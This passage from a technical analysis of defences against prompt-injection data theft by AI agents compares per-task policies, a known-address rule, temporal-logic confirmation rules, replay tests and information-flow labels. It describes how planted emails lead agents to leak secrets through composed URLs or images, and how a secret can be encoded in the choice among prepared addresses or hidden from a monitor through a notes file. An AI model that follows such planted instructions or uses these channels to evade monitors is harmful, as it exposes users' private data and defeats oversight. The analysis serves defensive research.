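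A list tied to the user's request avoids this problem, because a stranger can't get onto it by writing to the user. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a separate model write a policy for each task before the agent reads anything, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy requires the agent to list the invoices first, then allows a payment only to Acme and only for an amount on an invoice the agent has read.

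The security test was unusually demanding because it assumed that the attacker controlled the agent completely and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. Lists of permitted tools, also written for each task, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the tool lists ruled out 32.4%.

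Many of these attacks aren't data thefts, so the percentages don't apply to the cases in this history. The method does include attackers who change their plan after a block, which judging one recorded trace can't account for.

Agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without it. Some failures came from policies based on wrong guesses about the data, such as one written for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

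Sapien needs to start from a trustworthy request, but a stranger's email started each run of the McKinsey replica. Tiffany and colleagues accept a similar limit when a user tells the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, because anyone who can edit the list can add a malicious task. A company whose agent has a public inbox would have to choose the permitted recipients in advance.

### Addresses the agent didn't compose

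In most of the web leaks, the agent wrote the secret into an address that hadn't existed before. The known-address rule targets this step. Anthropic's web-fetching tool already has a similar restriction, though it applies whether or not the agent has read a secret.

The known-address rule has to compare the whole address. In ShadowLeak, the planted email could contain the attacker's basic web address, but the address with the employee's name added would be new, so the rule would block it. If the rule also covers images, it stops EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Both relayed data through approved Microsoft services, which a list of trusted destinations would allow, but each address contained a secret and so had never appeared before.

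It also lets Deep Research do some of the work that the original rule blocks. If an email contains the web address of a background-check firm, the agent can open that site after reading the email. It still can't search for the firm by name if searches count as sends, because the agent writes the query itself.

The monitor must not count the model's own text as an earlier appearance of an address, or the agent could write an address and then open it. An agent could also save a new address in a notes file and read the file back. The address would then arrive in a genuine answer to a genuine lookup, so the repair that Kekatos and colleagues found for planted contacts wouldn't help. To catch this, the monitor has to record that the agent wrote the file.

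Even a perfect record leaves a gap. An attacker can plant a list of finished addresses and have the agent leak a secret through its choice among them, as CamoLeak did with images. If there are n addresses, k visits can distinguish nᵏ secrets. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so the attacker needs:

| Addresses prepared in advance | Visits needed to leak the code |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
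| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

This assumes that every visit reaches the server in order. If the agent's software keeps copies of pages and doesn't request the same one twice, the attacker can prepare ten addresses for each position in the code, 60 in all.

Requiring the addresses to be public doesn't prevent the leak, because the attacker can publish them weeks earlier and wait for search engines to record them. A public record shows that nobody made up the address from this user's data, but the agent's choice of address still reveals information. Limiting the number of visits helps only if the monitor also limits how many addresses an outsider can supply, because a single visit can leak the secret if the list is long enough.

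Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the same leak in their own system, since a hijacked agent can send a signal through the order of permitted calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* also acknowledges this leak. The base rule doesn't have it for web visits if it counts every visit as a send. The known-address rule could close the leak by accepting only addresses that the user typed, but Deep Research could then no longer follow search results after reading mail. That would remove most of the ordinary work that the known-address rule allows and the base rule blocks.

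Leaking a secret through the choice of which addresses to visit is harder than adding it to an address, because the model has to encode the data correctly, often over several steps. The known-address rule therefore makes a long document considerably harder to steal but does little to protect a login code.

### Asking the user instead

A confirmation rule doesn't need to decide which sends are safe, because it leaves that to the user. Xiao and colleagues include one among the policies that their monitor, ContrAgent, can enforce. In words, a send needs a new confirmation after the agent has read untrusted content. With U for "until" and ∨ for "or", the printed formula amounts to:

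(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send

The formula forbids the agent from sending anything before a confirmation occurs. This doesn't match the description, because the formula has no term for the untrusted read. It blocks an unconfirmed send even if the agent has read nothing. It also allows a session in which the user confirms something at the start, then the agent reads a planted email and sends out private data.

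Adding the missing term repairs part of this:

G(untrusted → X((¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send))

The agent now needs a new confirmation before it can send after each untrusted read. But one confirmation lets it send any number of times until the next untrusted read. The user could approve a harmless reply, and the agent could then send the stolen data. Each approval must therefore cover one exact call, as Dongol's analysis also suggests, and this is what "approved" means in the table of rules above.

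Xiao and colleagues credit this confirmation policy with ContrAgent's results on AgentDojo, but the policies they describe for that test involved no user confirmation. ContrAgent blocked a call if its target came from a tool result, the user hadn't mentioned that target, and it wasn't among the task's legitimate targets.

With GPT-4o as the agent, this cut the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 71.8% of the tasks, one task fewer than the 72.6% it completed with no defence. A classifier that looks for planted text cut successful attacks slightly further, to 7.95%, but the agent completed only 41.9% of the tasks.

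However, ContrAgent took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions. A company's monitor wouldn't have such solutions, so it would probably either block more ordinary work or miss more attacks. The check also compares values literally, so it can lose track of information that the model has reworded.

ContrAgent also supervised live agents on customer service tasks with written procedures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, correct handling of forbidden requests rose from 32% to 98%, while completion of permitted ones fell only from 91% to 90%. This test had no planted instructions, so it didn't measure protection against theft. The results suggest that rules about the order of events needn't interfere much with permitted work when written for a particular job.

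None of these results measures how well people judge confirmation requests. If a user approves everything, the confirmation rule permits every theft that the base rule would stop. Claude Desktop users could approve a tool once and stop watching. In the WhatsApp attack, even a careful user would have seen only an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi".

The base rule covers so many sends that it worsens the "confirmation fatigue" that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* warns about. If a mail assistant answers forty messages a day and asks for approval each time, the user will have seen a long run of harmless requests before a malicious one arrives. Tiffany and colleagues' design returns a refusal to the agent, so that it can correct itself without interrupting the user. Meta's rule instead falls back on human approval for the agents that would ask most often.

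Coding agents have been moving away from these prompts. In 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic had changed the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans to "auto mode", which asks for far fewer approvals.

Confirmation makes most sense in combination with a list. After a secret read, the agent could send freely to trusted destinations and would ask about any other:

G(send ∧ ¬trusted ∧ ¬approved → ¬P secret)

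The McKinsey replica could then email consultants freely and would ask a person for approval only when it tried to email a stranger. Someone who gets one request a week is more likely to read it than someone who gets forty a day. The combination still has every weakness of the list, including relays.

### What recorded sessions can test

These rules are easy to state, and researchers have plenty of recorded attacks to test them on. The replay study by Kekatos and colleagues shows why we have learned little from such tests so far. They converted each recorded run into a list of typed events, such as a payment or an approval, and passed the list to MonPoly, an existing program that checks events against temporal-logic formulas. They did not have to run any model again, so they tested every rule on the same behaviour.

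Besides AgentDojo, the evaluation used STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which each call looks harmless until the last one does the damage. The five rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 of these attacks (71.8%). Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347. This agreement is good evidence that the software works, but it doesn't show that the rules are good.

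Written as a formula, each rule's demand for prior approval is:

G(risky → P approval)

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so "P approval" is always false and the formula becomes G ¬risky, which bans all risky actions. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

Better record-keeping alone wouldn't fix this. In AgentDojo, the user speaks once, at the beginning, so they can't approve anything the agent proposes later. STAC's users can speak again, but only three of its 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step.

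For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations in which agents must ask the user before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave permission before the change. So approvals are common where the conversation allows them. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it doesn't test whether a confirmation rule would stop one.

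Testing the other narrower rules also requires data that is missing from existing records. The two-trigger rule needs a record of which results outsiders could have written. The trusted-destination rule needs to specify who receives each message, and only 38.8% of the AgentDojo runs identify a recipient or payee. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve details for every event, including its time, source, recipient, approval and level of trust. The base rule needs much less data. AgentDojo already records the order of calls, so someone could use it to test the base rule after labelling each tool as a secret read, a send, both or neither.

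### Following the data itself

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels data instead of relying on the order of events. In the attack on the McKinsey replica, it would store the stranger's email where the model that chooses the tools can't see it. A second model, which has no tools, would read the email and return only what the task needs, such as the customer's name. The customer's records would carry a label listing the employees who may read them. The agent could then email the records to the right consultant, who is on the label, but a policy check would block it from sending them to the attacker. The base rule would block both emails. However, somebody has to assign the labels, and the model has to plan with data it can't see. With GPT-4o and its policies switched on, FIDES completed 59.0% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 52.5% of its banking tasks.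 The simple agent completed 37.0% and 37.5% with policies, and 75.0% and 98.8% without them.
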